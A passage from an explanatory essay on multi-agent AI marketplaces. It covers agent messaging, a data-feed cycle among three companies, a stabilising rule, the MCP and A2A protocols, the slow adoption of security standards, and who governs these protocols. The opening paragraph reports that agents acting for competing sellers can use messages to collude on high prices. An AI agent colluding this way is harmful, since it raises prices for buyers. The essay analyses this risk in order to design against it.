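When messages do make agents steadier, the result may still be bad for other people. Messages increased cooperation and raised the players' scores in the experiments, but cooperation between competing sellers can mean high prices. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free-form messages between agents with structured data, partly because this leaves sellers fewer ways to collude. A marketplace that followed this advice would lose the full sentences that worked best in the experiments. It might do better to allow free text between a buyer and its supplier but not between competing sellers.

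### Putting a rule into a protocol

The feed cycle would end under a rule that a company sharing its feed must keep buying directly until its partner leaves. Suppose all three companies start by buying directly and the marketplace handles their requests one at a time. Company 1 asks first and shares company 2's feed. Company 2 now has to keep buying directly, and company 3 also buys directly because company 1 no longer has a feed to share. No company can then save money by making a change the rule allows.

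The marketplace needs to know only who supplies whom, not what anyone prefers. But Company 1 saves $40 a day merely because it asked first, so agents would race to make the first request. The rule also fails if the companies trade through different marketplaces or deal with one another directly. In either case, it would have to be part of a protocol that all their agents use.

Two such protocols are already in wide use. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give agents a common way to use outside tools. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents give one another tasks. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that A2A lets agents advertise what they can do and track the progress of a task, but doesn't require them to expose their plans, tools or prompts. Operators can therefore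 keep their methods private, as they do in BGP.

This makes cycles hard to spot. In the feed ring, every purchase and sharing agreement could count as a successfully completed task, and no single task's status would show that the group was cycling. Xiong and colleagues list how to diagnose coordination failures when task status alone isn't enough as an open question for A2A. They expect that agents in real use will need more detailed records than the protocol guarantees.

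It is probably cheaper to add a stabilising rule early. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, describe how long the internet took to adopt security measures that already worked:

| Measure | Purpose | Standard published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts web traffic | 2000 | Half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017 |
| DNSSEC | Authenticates the look-up of internet names | 2005 | Below 10% in 2026 |

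RPKI, which checks whether a network is entitled to announce a block of addresses in BGP, reached 50% coverage only recently. Early adopters of such measures had to pay for them, and many of the benefits arrived only once others had joined. HTTPS finally spread after a free service made it easy to set up, browsers started to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required it on federal websites.

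MCP has already had a similar problem. In March 2025, its developers added a way to authorise access to restricted tools, and a later study found a flaw in 96.6% of the tested servers that used it. The developers introduced a better method in November 2025, but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

Bucknall and colleagues write about security, so it is an inference that stability rules would spread just as slowly. They might spread even more slowly. A website that adopts HTTPS protects its own visitors, whatever other sites do. But in the feed ring, a company that ends the cycle by always buying directly pays more, and its neighbour gets the benefit.

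A few companies could decide whether the main agent protocols get such a rule. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has managed MCP since December 2025 and A2A since August 2026. Its eight top-tier members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, the next tier shares one seat, and the lower tiers have none. Within MCP, two lead maintainers appointed for life have the final say.

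By contrast, anyone can take part in the IETF, which maintains the BGP standard, and a committee of ten randomly chosen contributors appoints much of its leadership. Critics argue that large companies still dominate because they can pay staff to participate full-time.

Concentrated control could help because a small group can add a rule to a protocol early, before thousands of companies would have to change their software. But the foundation's leading members also sell models and services to companies on every side of a dispute, and a rule that ends a cycle determines which of those companies gives up its first choice.
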